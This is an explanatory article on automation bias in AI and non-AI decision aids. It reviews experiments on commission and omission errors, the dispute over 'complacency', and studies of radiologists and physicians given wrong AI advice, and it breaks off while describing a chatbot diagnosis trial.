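# Automation bias and the harms of AI tools that assist human decisions

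## The claim that assistance can make people worse off

A decision aid is an automated tool that informs, alerts or advises a person who then makes the decision. Some decision aids use AI, such as a chatbot that a lawyer consults about a contract, but many do not, such as a low-altitude alarm in a cockpit. A typical AI example is software for reading mammograms (breast X-rays), which marks the spots on an image where it computes a raised chance of cancer. A radiologist looks at the image and the marks and decides whether to call the patient back for more tests.

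The software assists the radiologist because she still decides. It would replace her if the hospital let it sort the scans and send out the letters on its own. The same program can do either, and a single job often includes some tasks that AI could take over and others that it could not. In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) notes that AI may read mammograms better than a radiologist and still be poor at the twenty-six other tasks that an occupational database lists for the job, such as comforting a worried patient.

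AI assistance is now common in the workplace. According to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* survey page, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year as of August 2026, 32% used it a few times a week or more, and 16% used it daily. In May 2026, 65% of employees whose employers had brought in AI told Gallup that it had improved their productivity, but the survey did not measure output. Kemp (2026) reported for Gallup in November, in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, that frequent users also say they now spend less time searching and writing. Searching less saves time, but it can also be the start of automation bias, the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own search for information and one's own weighing of it.

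The case for offering help seems to need little argument. A radiologist who has the marks can still do everything she could do without them, and that includes ignoring them. If the marks are good she gains; if they are bad she decides as she would have decided anyway. Decision theory has an exact version of this. Without a signal, a person picks the one action with the best expected result. With a signal, she can pick a different action for each value the signal might take. Picking the same action every time remains one of her options, so:

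average, over all signals, of the best expected result given that signal ≥ best expected result with no signal

The inequality is correct, but people dispute whether its assumptions hold in practice. It assumes that the signal takes no time or effort to read, that the user knows how often it is wrong and how much it repeats what she has already seen, and that using it changes neither her nor her job. A working radiologist may meet none of these conditions. Checking each mark that the aid puts on an image takes time. A mark draws her attention to one part of the image, and an image with no marks can lead her to stop searching early. If she relies on the marks for years, she may get worse at spotting abnormalities herself. She also has less freedom to ignore the marks if her employer logs every decision that departs from the aid's recommendation and asks her to explain it.

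The claim against the optimistic view is that assistance can do harm even when people are free to ignore it. This is weaker than the claim that assistance usually does harm, which the evidence contradicts. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) summarizes current knowledge as showing that skilled users of an AI assistant get more done, while those who trust it with tasks it cannot handle may do worse than they would without it.

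### Worse than what?

Much of the disagreement about decision aids comes from people judging them by different standards. There are at least five, and a tool can meet one and fail the rest. The figures below are invented and describe a radiologist who reads 1,000 scans and an aid that classifies 900 of them correctly on its own.

| Comparison | Yardstick | Result with the aid | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
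| The same person unaided | 800 of 1,000 scans right | 860 right | Better |
| The aid alone | 900 of 1,000 right | 860 right | Worse |
| Only the scans where the aid is wrong | 70 of 100 right when unaided | 30 right | Worse |
| After the aid is gone | 800 of 1,000 right before it came | 760 right after two years with it | Worse |
| Working life | Rates her control over her work at 7 out of 10 | Rates it at 4 | Worse |

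The vendor of this tool could truthfully advertise an improvement, because sixty more patients in every thousand get a correct reading than before. An article from the business school MIT Sloan gives the usual name for this result, augmentation, which means that a person does better with the aid than without it. The comparison is with the unaided baseline, which is how well the same people, or comparable ones, do the task with no aid.

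Synergy is a stricter test, which requires the person with the aid to do better than both the person alone and the aid alone. Here the radiologist overruled the software in some cases where it was right, and the pair got forty fewer scans right than the software would have alone. This pattern is common. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than a hundred experiments and found that the combination did worse on average than the better of its two members. Whether this counts as a harm depends on the alternatives. If the hospital could lawfully and safely let the software decide, patients are worse off with the radiologist in the process. If it could not, the software's score of 900 was never attainable, and the fair comparison is with her unaided work. The test also gets harder to pass as aids improve, even if the people who use them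 get no worse.

The average conceals a good deal. Of the 900 scans that the software reads correctly, the radiologist alone would have got 730 right, and with the marks she gets 830. On the 100 that it misreads she drops from 70 to 30. She has gained a hundred correct readings and lost forty. If *p* is the share of cases in which the aid is right, the net effect of having it is:

*p* × (improvement when the aid is right) − (1 − *p*) × (loss when the aid is wrong)

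With these figures, the net gain is 0.9 × 0.111 − 0.1 × 0.4, or about 6 more correct readings in every hundred scans. If the aid became less accurate but the radiologist kept responding to right and wrong marks at the same rates, the benefit would vanish once the aid was right in about 78% of cases, just below her own 80%. The calculation also counts all errors equally. Suppose that, in every thousand scans, the forty lost readings were mostly missed cancers and the hundred gained ones were mostly false alarms avoided. The tool would then do net harm if a lost reading did more than two and a half times as much harm as a gained one did good. The lost readings may also be concentrated in one kind of patient, and those patients would be worse off even though the hospital's average accuracy rose.

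None of this can show how the radiologist's own ability has changed, because she has had the aid in every reading so far. Peh and colleagues distinguish the effects people achieve *with* a technology from the effects *of* the technology on them, and propose measuring a person's own understanding with the AI switched off. They are concerned with job testing, where a candidate can paste the task into a chatbot, submit its reply and score as well as a skilled user. The same confusion can arise in a hospital, where a rise in a department's accuracy after it installs an aid is little evidence of how well its staff would do if the system failed, or on scans from a new machine that the software reads badly.

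Working life needs its own measures, such as stress, autonomy and standing among colleagues, because accuracy can rise while the job gets worse. The invented radiologist might read scans more accurately but feel less in control, because her quota also went up or because a manager now sees every override.

Organisations seldom make all five comparisons, and many do not even make the first one well. Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that they tend to overestimate how effective their existing systems are.

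### Where the argument comes from

Efforts to build computers that help people think, rather than think for them, date from around 1960. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) foresaw a partnership in which people set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while machines do the routine work in between. He had recorded his own working hours in 1957 and found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by finding figures, converting them into comparable form and plotting graphs. He was the only subject and knew that this was thin evidence, but he still expected the partnership to do intellectual work much more effectively than a person alone. He also noticed that he had assumed computers would improve thinking if they could take part in it, and wrote that this assumption "may require justification".

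Licklider gave the computer a "clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and pattern-matching, which is the work that mammogram software does. He was also uneasy about systems that already existed in 1960, which engineers had meant to automate fully but could not. The people left in these systems were "there more to help than to be helped", because they did whatever the machine could not do.

The engineer Douglas Engelbart (1963), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, was more systematic. He defined augmenting the intellect as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, comprehend it and solve it. A tool that yields better answers but leaves its user understanding less would count as augmentation in the bare sense of better performance, but it would fall short of Engelbart's aim. He did not expect to raise anyone's native intelligence. The system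 that becomes more intelligent consists of a person together with language, artifacts and methods, and training in their use. On this view, a drop in performance when the artifact is taken away is no more troubling than an accountant being slower without a spreadsheet. The worrying case is the one in the table, where the person ends up below the level at which she started. Engelbart's framework allows for that too. He held that a change in one capability spreads up and down through all the others, and that no existing theory could predict the result, so researchers would have to experiment.

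Many of the early warnings came from human-factors research, the study of how people work with equipment. It focused on aircraft cockpits and industrial control rooms, where automation had already taken over much of the routine work. In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating the easy parts of a job can make the rest of it harder. She cited a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Bainbridge also knew of a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much people value their skills. Automation did not have to make the job miserable, though. In a preliminary study she summarised, operators reported less stress and better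 health where the process was easy to control, whether by hand or with adequate automatic equipment.

In 1997 the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and the engineer Victor Riley sorted this experience into four terms that the field still uses. *Use* is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is over-reliance, which leads people to monitor poorly or make biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect of automation that would have helped, often because of false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley blame designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the condition is. Suppose 5 scans in 1,000 show cancer, and an alarm catches all five but also goes off for 5% of the healthy ones. It will sound about 55 times, and about 50 of those alarms will be false. A radiologist who learns to ignore the alarm is responding sensibly to her experience, but she will eventually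 ignore it when a scan does show cancer.

Their last term, *abuse*, shifts the blame to designers and managers who automate a function without regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the machine's. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can cause both misuse and disuse. If they are right, telling the radiologist to be more careful doesn't address the cause, because someone else chose the sensitivity of the alarm and the number of scans per hour.

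Sociologists of work had been making a related charge, with less interest in error rates. Harry Braverman, an American Marxist who had worked as a coppersmith, argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that managers use machinery to separate the planning of work from its execution, so that managers hold the knowledge and workers only carry out the tasks. Critics replied that he underrated workers' resistance and the new skills that machines require. Braverman's "deskilling" was a change in jobs, but the word now often means a person's loss of a skill through disuse. The two don't always happen together, since a job may stop requiring a skill long before the worker forgets it.

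Shoshana Zuboff studied pulp and paper mills and several kinds of office for *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988). She observed that a computer that carries out a task also produces data about it, an effect she called "informating". Workers can use the data to learn more about the process than they ever knew, or managers can use it to watch the workers, and Zuboff thought the outcome was largely a choice. Some of the paper-mill operators rejected the automated controllers, a case of disuse that had little to do with false alarms.

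### The case for preferring assistance

The economic case for assisting people rather than automating their work, despite these harms, is that assistance preserves their bargaining power. Brynjolfsson argues that when machines let people do things they could not do before, the people remain indispensable and can insist on a share of what they produce. When machines copy what people already do, workers become easier to replace and lose that power, first in the labour market and then in politics. The "Turing Trap", named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human, is the state in which this has gone so far that those without power have no way to improve their lot.

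Brynjolfsson thinks that the market favours the trap. Researchers like to replicate human abilities because they know the goal is achievable. Businesses find it simple to swap a machine into an existing task, and payroll is the largest item in most budgets. He counters with a thought experiment in which the ancient Greeks automated all the work they did. They would have had leisure and free clay pots but no modern medicine, because most of the value created since then came from goods and services that nobody at the time could make. He also points out that the market price of an hour of labour has grown more than tenfold since 1820, and he thinks augmentation mattered far more than automation over that period.

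Mammogram software doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. It looks like assistance because it doesn't replace the radiologist, but it copies something she could already do. Brynjolfsson's argument also depends on useful knowledge staying in people's heads, where no employer can own it. If an aid records a radiologist's judgements while her unaided skill declines, that knowledge moves from her head into the hospital's systems. She could keep her job and still lose much of the bargaining power that assistance was meant to protect.

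Other economists doubt that the choice between the two paths matters as much as Brynjolfsson believes. In *The Turing Transformation*, a 2023 reply to him, Ajay Agrawal and colleagues question whether AI research that takes human performance as its benchmark leads to the inequality and job losses he fears. It is also hard to say which path a given tool is on. Navigation software, for example, replaces the street knowledge that licensed taxi drivers spent years memorising, but it assists every other driver.

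## How people miss a machine's errors and follow its wrong advice

A commission error is following an aid's wrong advice although other available information contradicts it. A driver makes one if her navigation software directs her into a street with a no-entry sign and she turns in. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. If the software usually announces roadworks, the driver may stop looking out for them and brake late for some that it has no record of. In both cases she has all the information she would have had without the software, but she makes less use of it.

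An influential explanation of both errors concerns attention. Raja Parasuraman, who had helped to define misuse and disuse, developed it with the psychologist Dietrich Manzey in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They reviewed experiments on automation bias and on complacency, which means checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. Researchers had mostly studied these problems separately, but Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both.

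The process begins with an aid that is right nearly all the time and a user whose other work competes for her attention. Checking the aid against the raw information takes effort and almost always confirms its advice, so she checks less often or less thoroughly. Usually nothing goes wrong, which makes the next check seem even less worthwhile. When the aid eventually fails, she misses a problem it didn't flag (an omission error) or follows a wrong instruction (a commission error).

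Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe this as a loop that reinforces itself. They expected a second loop to counteract it, because a user who notices the aid's error trusts it less and checks it more. Their experiments supported this, and failures affected people more strongly than a run of good advice did. But this correction only happens if the user notices the failure. For example, a driver who never learns that she missed something has no reason to look harder next time, because as far as she knows the software has never failed.

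It can be reasonable to check an aid less often, since someone who verified everything it did would get little use out of it. Users go wrong when they check less than the aid's reliability warrants, and they seldom know exactly how reliable it is.

### Competing tasks and expert users

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experiment to show how complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to step in when the routine missed one. For some people, the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For the others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. People in the constant group detected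 33% of the malfunctions the routine missed, compared with 82% in the other group. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

Some of the people with a constant routine had a poor one throughout, so the idea that good automation makes people careless cannot fully explain the result. Perhaps any steady routine lets people settle on how much to watch it and then stop reconsidering.

When monitoring was the only task, people caught nearly every failure, whatever the routine's reliability. This may explain why the earlier *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1989) found no clear sign of complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey point out that its participants had no competing tasks. Tests of new aids could have the same problem. A hospital that tries out mammogram software on radiologists in a quiet room with nothing else to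 do may see far fewer missed errors than it will on a busy ward.

Parasuraman and Manzey found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not remove the complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented the bias. Some of the evidence comes from flight simulator trials described in Aviation Today. Experimenters reminded pilots beforehand of five signs of an engine fire besides the warning, then had the warning system falsely announce a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

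Pilots may also misremember what they checked. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that airline pilots explaining their decisions tended to remember signs that they expected but that had not been there. An interview after an incident is therefore weak evidence of whether the crew checked.

Unlike either result above, a 2001 experiment by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder, which Manzey and colleagues summarise, shows how pilots did without an aid. The pilots had to deal with ice on the wings or the tail. They made considerably more correct decisions with an accurate aid than with none. With an inaccurate aid they made fewer than with none, although they could feel from the aircraft's movements that the aid was wrong. The inaccurate aid reduced correct decisions more when it recommended a response than when it only identified where the ice was.

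### Skitka's comparison of aided and unaided monitoring

The psychologist Linda Skitka ran the best-known comparison of the same task with and without an aid. *Automation*, her final report to NASA, describes how 80 students performed a simplified flight task. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also pressed a button whenever a map showed their aircraft passing a marked point, and other buttons when the needle on a gauge entered the red zone. Each student did eight runs of a little over eight minutes, with 100 events in all.

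Half the students had an automated monitoring aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Skitka told them that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, but that their other instruments were always accurate. The aid was right on 88 of the 100 events, missed six, and gave a wrong directive on the other six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to flag, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. On the 88 events where the aid was right, they responded correctly to 83.03 on average, compared with 71.85 for the unaided students. Despite the errors the aid caused, the aided group scored higher over all 100 events, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68.

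Two other results complicate the attentional account. If the aid had freed attention for other work, the aided students should have tracked the target better, but Skitka found no significant difference. The aided students did not find the job any easier either. Tracking scores varied a great deal, so the measure may have been too noisy to show a modest gain. In Manzey and colleagues' experiment, the most automated aid did help people with a secondary task, recording a reading every minute.

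On average, Skitka's students underestimated the aid's reliability. It announced 94% of events and 94% of its directives were correct, but they put both figures at about 82%. They knew the aid was fallible but did not check it accordingly, which is hard to explain if automation bias is simply an excess of trust. Philosophers still discuss that explanation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) considers an "overtrust" account alongside one that treats the bias as a mental short cut.

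Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more of its wrong directives (a correlation of 0.66) and missed more events that it didn't flag (0.44). Those who estimated that it gave wrong directives more often made fewer errors of both kinds. Skitka describes this last result the other way round, as if the students who thought the aid most reliable had made the fewest errors, and calls the results "somewhat contradictory". But the correlations in her table are negative and the measure is the estimated rate of failure, so it appears that the students who thought the aid least reliable made the fewest errors, and on that reading the results are consistent.

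Later writers usually cite the 1999 journal version of this experiment, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, by Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. They tend to focus on the errors, as evidence that people do better without an aid than with an imperfect one. Aviation Today accurately reported that students with the aid had error rates of 65% when it gave wrong prompts and 41% when it gave no prompt, while students without the aid had an error rate of 3% on the same unprompted events. The article did not mention that the aided students got more events right overall, so a reader could easily conclude that they would have done better without the aid.

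The NASA report also seems to contain a mistake. The abstract of *Automation* gives the aided students' accuracy on the six unflagged events as 65%, but they missed 2.44 of the six on average, which is an accuracy of 59%. The 65% matches the rate at which they followed wrong directives.

### How reliable the aid has to be

The aided students' advantage depended on how often their aid was right. The calculation for the invented radiologist works on Skitka's data as well.

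| Events | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without it | Difference per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 | +0.127 |
| Aid silent or wrong | 12 | 5.64 | 11.83 | −0.516 |
| All | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +0.050 |

Having the aid gained 11.18 correct responses over the 88 events where it was right, or about 0.127 per event. It lost 6.19 over the other twelve, or about 0.516 per event. One failure therefore cancelled the benefit of about four successes. If *p* is the share of events on which the aid is right, it breaks even when:

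0.127 × *p* = 0.516 × (1 − *p*)

*p* = 0.516 ÷ (0.127 + 0.516) ≈ 0.80

An aid that was right on more than about 80% of events would help these students on balance, and a less reliable one would harm them. With an aid that was right on 70% of events, they would have got six to seven fewer events right per hundred than students with no aid.

Wrong directives did more harm than missed alerts. Aided students gave about 0.38 fewer correct responses per event than unaided students when the aid failed to alert them, and about 0.65 fewer when it gave a wrong directive. The aid would have had to be right about 75% of the time to break even with unaided work if it failed only by missing alerts, and about 84% if it failed only by giving wrong directives. A designer can often trade one kind of failure for the other by changing how readily the aid issues alerts, although more frequent false alarms may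 also lead people to ignore it.

All these figures hold only if people would behave the same way with a better or worse aid, and they probably wouldn't. Students whose aid was wrong on four events in ten would notice sooner and check more, which would reduce the loss from its errors and perhaps also the gain from its successes. Skitka tested only one level of reliability, so her data cannot show how large this effect would be.

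The scoring probably makes the break-even point too high. On events the aid failed to flag, Skitka counted any response as a success, even the wrong button, because it showed that the student had noticed something. On ordinary events, only the correct response counted. On events where the aid gave a wrong directive, an error meant following it, and students without an aid had no directive to follow. These rules help explain why the unaided group scored nearly 99% on the twelve events where the aid failed but only 82% on the other 88. If they had scored 82% on the twelve as well, the loss per event would fall to about 0.35 and the break-even point to about 73%. Stricter scoring would also have lowered the aided group's scores, so a fair figure probably lies between 73% and 80%.

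That is close to the best-known estimate from other research. In 2007 the engineering psychologists Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined results from 20 studies of imperfect diagnostic aids and found that people did worse with an aid than without one when its reliability fell below about 70%. Their data, unlike Skitka's, came from aids of many different reliabilities and so account for people adjusting to the aid they have. They also found that reliability mattered more when people had a heavy workload, as the attentional account predicts.

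An aid breaks even when its accuracy equals the loss from wrong advice divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from correct advice. The gain and the loss both depend on how well people do unaided, so neither 70% nor 80% is a safe level for aids in general. Someone who already gets 98% of cases right can gain at most two percentage points from correct advice, while wrong advice could lower her accuracy by far more. An aid that is right 90% of the time might easily do her harm, but it could be very useful to a beginner who gets half the cases right.

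### Failing to look, and looking without seeing

Skitka's students might have followed wrong directives either because they didn't look at the gauges or because they looked and then gave the aid more weight. Designers might help people who don't look by making a gauge more prominent, but that would do little for people who see the gauge and discount it.

To separate the two explanations, Skitka gave 200 other students written scenarios in which they did not have to look for anything. In one, a pilot hears a bang and smells smoke. The computer indicates that the first engine is on fire and recommends turning it off, but the gauges show that the first engine is normal and the second is failing. The other scenarios concerned a car that might be overheating and a nuclear reactor that might have lost its coolant. Skitka told the students how often the computer and the gauges were right and asked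 what they would do, varying these figures and the risks from one question to the next.

Skitka scored each choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. A general preference for the computer would have produced a positive average, but the averages were 0.01 for the aircraft, −0.01 for the car and 0.04 for the reactor. In the aircraft scenario, most students chose whichever source was more reliable. She concluded that people who make commission errors usually fail to look at the other information, and that they do not discount it when they see it.

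This is good evidence that people can weigh a computer against a gauge sensibly, but weaker evidence of what they do in a cockpit, where nobody tells them each instrument's reliability as a percentage and they have other tasks to do at the same time. In the aircraft scenario, the averages also hide two clusters of students, one leaning towards the computer and the other towards the gauges.

The scenarios suggested a different bias, a preference for acting, whatever the source of the advice. In the reactor scenario, students tended to side with the computer when it recommended a shutdown (an average of 0.36) and with the gauges when the gauges indicated one (−0.38). In the car scenario, they leaned towards stopping the car if they were in a safe neighbourhood, but not if they were in a dangerous one. A preference for acting could account for some of the 3.92 wrong directives that the aided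 students followed in the flight task, because those directives always told them to do something, while the gauges generally implied that they should do nothing or something else. It cannot account for the unflagged events they missed, where the error was to do nothing.

Skitka found that students working in pairs did no better than students working alone, although a second person should help if the main problem is that people don't look. The study tested 144 more students, all with the aid, of whom 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs as pilot and co-pilot. On average they missed 1.85 of the six unflagged events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong directives. The journal version, by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, reports the same result and adds that teaching people about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

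If one person misses about 31% of unflagged events, two people who check independently should both miss only about 10%. The pairs did worse than that, so they evidently did not check independently. The co-pilots had to do 75 multiplication problems as well as monitor, so, like the pilots, they had competing work. Skitka also cites research on social loafing, people's tendency to try less hard in a group. In one study, people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. A hospital that has two radiologists read each scan may have the same problem if both see the software's marks first.

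Manzey and colleagues recorded what people looked at, and their results do not fully agree with Skitka's conclusion. They trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, the students had to work out its cause and order the right repair. A quarter of them did this unaided, and the rest had one of three aids. The simplest only diagnosed the fault, the second also listed the necessary actions, and the most automated also carried them out once the student agreed. Readings from the tanks and valves appeared only when a student clicked on them, so the experimenters had a log of every check.

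At first, the aided students identified almost all the faults correctly, compared with 91% for the unaided group, and did so faster. They also kept checking the aid's diagnoses, opening on average 93.5% of the readings needed to verify them. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Of the 42 aided students, 18 accepted it, even though the experimenters had warned them that the aid was not perfect and had told them to check its diagnoses. Of the 14 unaided students, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

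According to the log, only seven of the 18 had skipped a necessary check. The other eleven had opened every reading they needed, and those readings plainly contradicted the aid. The students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who accepted the wrong diagnosis spent about as long as they had when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues think that many of the students who accepted it still went through the routine they had learned in training but no longer took in the readings.

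Timing alone cannot prove this, since a student might also read a gauge quickly, understand it and decide to believe the aid. In a second experiment, with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues therefore stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked which readings the student had opened and what they had shown. A student who had opened the right readings but could not report them had not taken them in, while one who reported that the readings contradicted the diagnosis but had still followed the aid had discounted the readings. The answers suggested that commission errors can arise in either of these ways as well as from incomplete checking.

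Skitka was probably right that discounting is not the whole explanation, but it does happen, and people can look at the evidence and still make an error. An organisation therefore can't rely on requiring people to open a file or click through the evidence. Eleven of Manzey's students would have met such a requirement. Eye-tracking, which researchers have since used on radiologists, has a similar limit because it records where people look, not what they take in.

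### The dispute over "complacency"

Some safety researchers think that the word "complacency" does more harm than good. In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that it is a folk label, a term from everyday speech that sounds like an explanation but only renames the problem. An investigator may conclude that a crew missed a failure because they were complacent, when the only evidence of their complacency is that they missed the failure. No finding could refute such an explanation, and it can be applied to almost any accident in which someone overlooked something. Calling operators complacent also blames them, though Parasuraman and Riley had traced many of these errors to designers and managers.

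Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that concepts of this kind are scientific because they make predictions that experiments can test. Parasuraman's 1993 experiment supports this. In it, people missed more failures when the automation's reliability was steady than when it varied, and when they had other tasks than when they had none. The attentional account of complacency gives reasons to expect both results, which a mere name for missing failures would not, and the experiment could have shown that account to be wrong.

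The reply holds for laboratory experiments, but it doesn't fully answer the point about accidents. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki had argued in 2000 that a missed failure is never enough to show complacency. Someone watching several instruments cannot look at all of them at once, so she would miss some failures even if she divided her attention perfectly. To call her complacent, an investigator has to work out how often she should have looked and show that she looked less often. The 1993 experiment measured only how many failures people detected, so it does not meet this standard.

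Manzey and colleagues did try to meet it, by working out which readings a student needed to verify the diagnosis of each fault and comparing these with the readings the student had opened. By that standard, most of their students were not complacent, including eleven of the 18 who accepted the wrong diagnosis. An investigator who knew only the outcome would probably have called all 18 complacent.

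## What wrong AI advice does to doctors and other experts

Skitka and Manzey tested students on simplified tasks. To find out whether professionals make the same errors with AI, researchers usually collect cases whose correct answers they know, such as mammograms from women whose later medical history shows whether they had cancer. They make sure the AI's advice is wrong on some cases, either by choosing ones that a real AI misread or by making up wrong advice. Then they compare how well people do on the same cases with and without the advice.

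Some studies compare wrong advice with right advice instead of with no advice. This makes the effect of wrong advice look larger, because people usually do better with right advice than they would alone. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues used this comparison in a 2023 experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the advice was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience clearly helped, but nobody read the mammograms without advice, so the results don't show how much wrong advice reduced accuracy compared with working unaided.

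Sarah Jabbour and colleagues did measure unaided accuracy in an experiment published the same year. As The Hospitalist reported, they surveyed hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Without AI, these clinicians diagnosed 73% of cases correctly. A standard AI model raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while a deliberately biased one lowered it by about 11. Explanations of the biased model's output did not significantly reduce that drop.

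### Cancers that the software missed

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied ten people who read mammograms for the NHS Breast Screening Programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 cases without AI, then judged the same 60 six weeks later with a real software product that marked suspicious regions and scored each from 10 to 100. Forty of the cases were cancers, of which the software had detected 26 and missed 14. Of the 20 healthy women's mammograms, it had wrongly marked 14 and correctly left six unmarked.

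Of the 14 cancers that the software missed, the median reader caught 71% (ten) when working alone, but only 39% (five or six) when using the software.

The software's false alarms had the opposite effect. Median specificity, the share of healthy women whom a reader correctly clears, rose from 21% to 39% on these cases, or from three women in 14 to five or six. Low scores on the marks may explain the improvement. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy woman's mammogram on which the software marked three regions, two with a score of 35 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers wanted to call her back when they read the image alone, but only two did after seeing the marks. The study counts these marks as false alarms, but a reader who knows that scores go up to 100 might find a 35 reassuring.

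The readers may also have been less willing to call women back in the second round, which would increase missed cancers and reduce false alarms. Everyone read without the software first, so the software's effect cannot be separated from anything else that changed over the six weeks. Giving half the readers the software in the first round would have solved this problem. Sensitivity on the 26 cancers that the software marked would also help test this explanation, because a general reluctance to call women back would have lowered it too.

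On the 28 cases that the software misread, the typical reader was right about 13 times alone and 11 times with the software. Total accuracy on these cases fell only slightly, but readers using the software called back fewer healthy women and missed more cancers, which is usually a far more serious error.

Readers' gaze changed much less than their decisions did. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with the software and 0.47 without it. On the false alarms, their fixations lasted 0.54 seconds with the software and 0.56 without it. AuntMinnie reports the shorter fixations for the missed cancers, but the abstract by Taib and colleagues and *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) both report them for the false alarms.

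The breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane thinks the eye-tracking data explain why readers missed the cancers. He writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that "the visual search itself contracted". This is probably too strong, because the rate of fixations fell by about 6%, while the number of cancers found fell by nearly half. An average over the whole image could hide a much larger change where the cancer was, but the readers may also have looked at the cancer without taking it in, like many of Manzey's students.

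Taib and colleagues call for caution about their results. As Hall reports, they tested one company's software on readers who had little experience with AI, and only six cases showed how readers behave when the software correctly marks nothing. Readers who had used the software for years might know its weaknesses better, or they might trust it more. Paola Clauser, a radiologist who wrote an editorial on the study, worries about greater trust because people used to good performance may not notice when an update to the software or the X-ray machine makes the AI perform worse. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of local cases.

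A year earlier, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) had reported more encouraging results from a similar experiment. Twelve radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, with and without AI. They were more accurate with the AI and took about as long, according to *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Neither sensitivity nor specificity clearly changed, but the study judged accuracy by how well the radiologists' ratings separated women with cancer from women without it, at every possible threshold for calling someone back. Ratings can improve by this measure even if few women cross the threshold that a radiologist uses.

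The radiologists in this study also spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This is efficient if the cancer is in a marked area, but they could miss a cancer elsewhere. Jessie Gommers suggested that low scores reassured the radiologists and let them move quickly through clearly normal cases. The same reassurance would do harm if the software gave a low score to a woman with cancer, so the two studies may well have observed the same habit, in one case helping and in the other doing harm.

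Gommers acknowledged this risk but thought it relatively low, because several studies have found that AI reads mammograms as well as radiologists do. This is only partly reassuring, because a radiologist who always followed an equally accurate AI would make just as many errors as before, though on different patients. She benefits only if she can sometimes tell which of them is right when they disagree.

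### Doctors advised by a chatbot

A chatbot gives a diagnosis in fluent prose, often with reasons, and doctors can decide whether to consult it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial that tested whether doctors would still follow a chatbot's mistakes. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT as well as their usual resources. Half the physicians got recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

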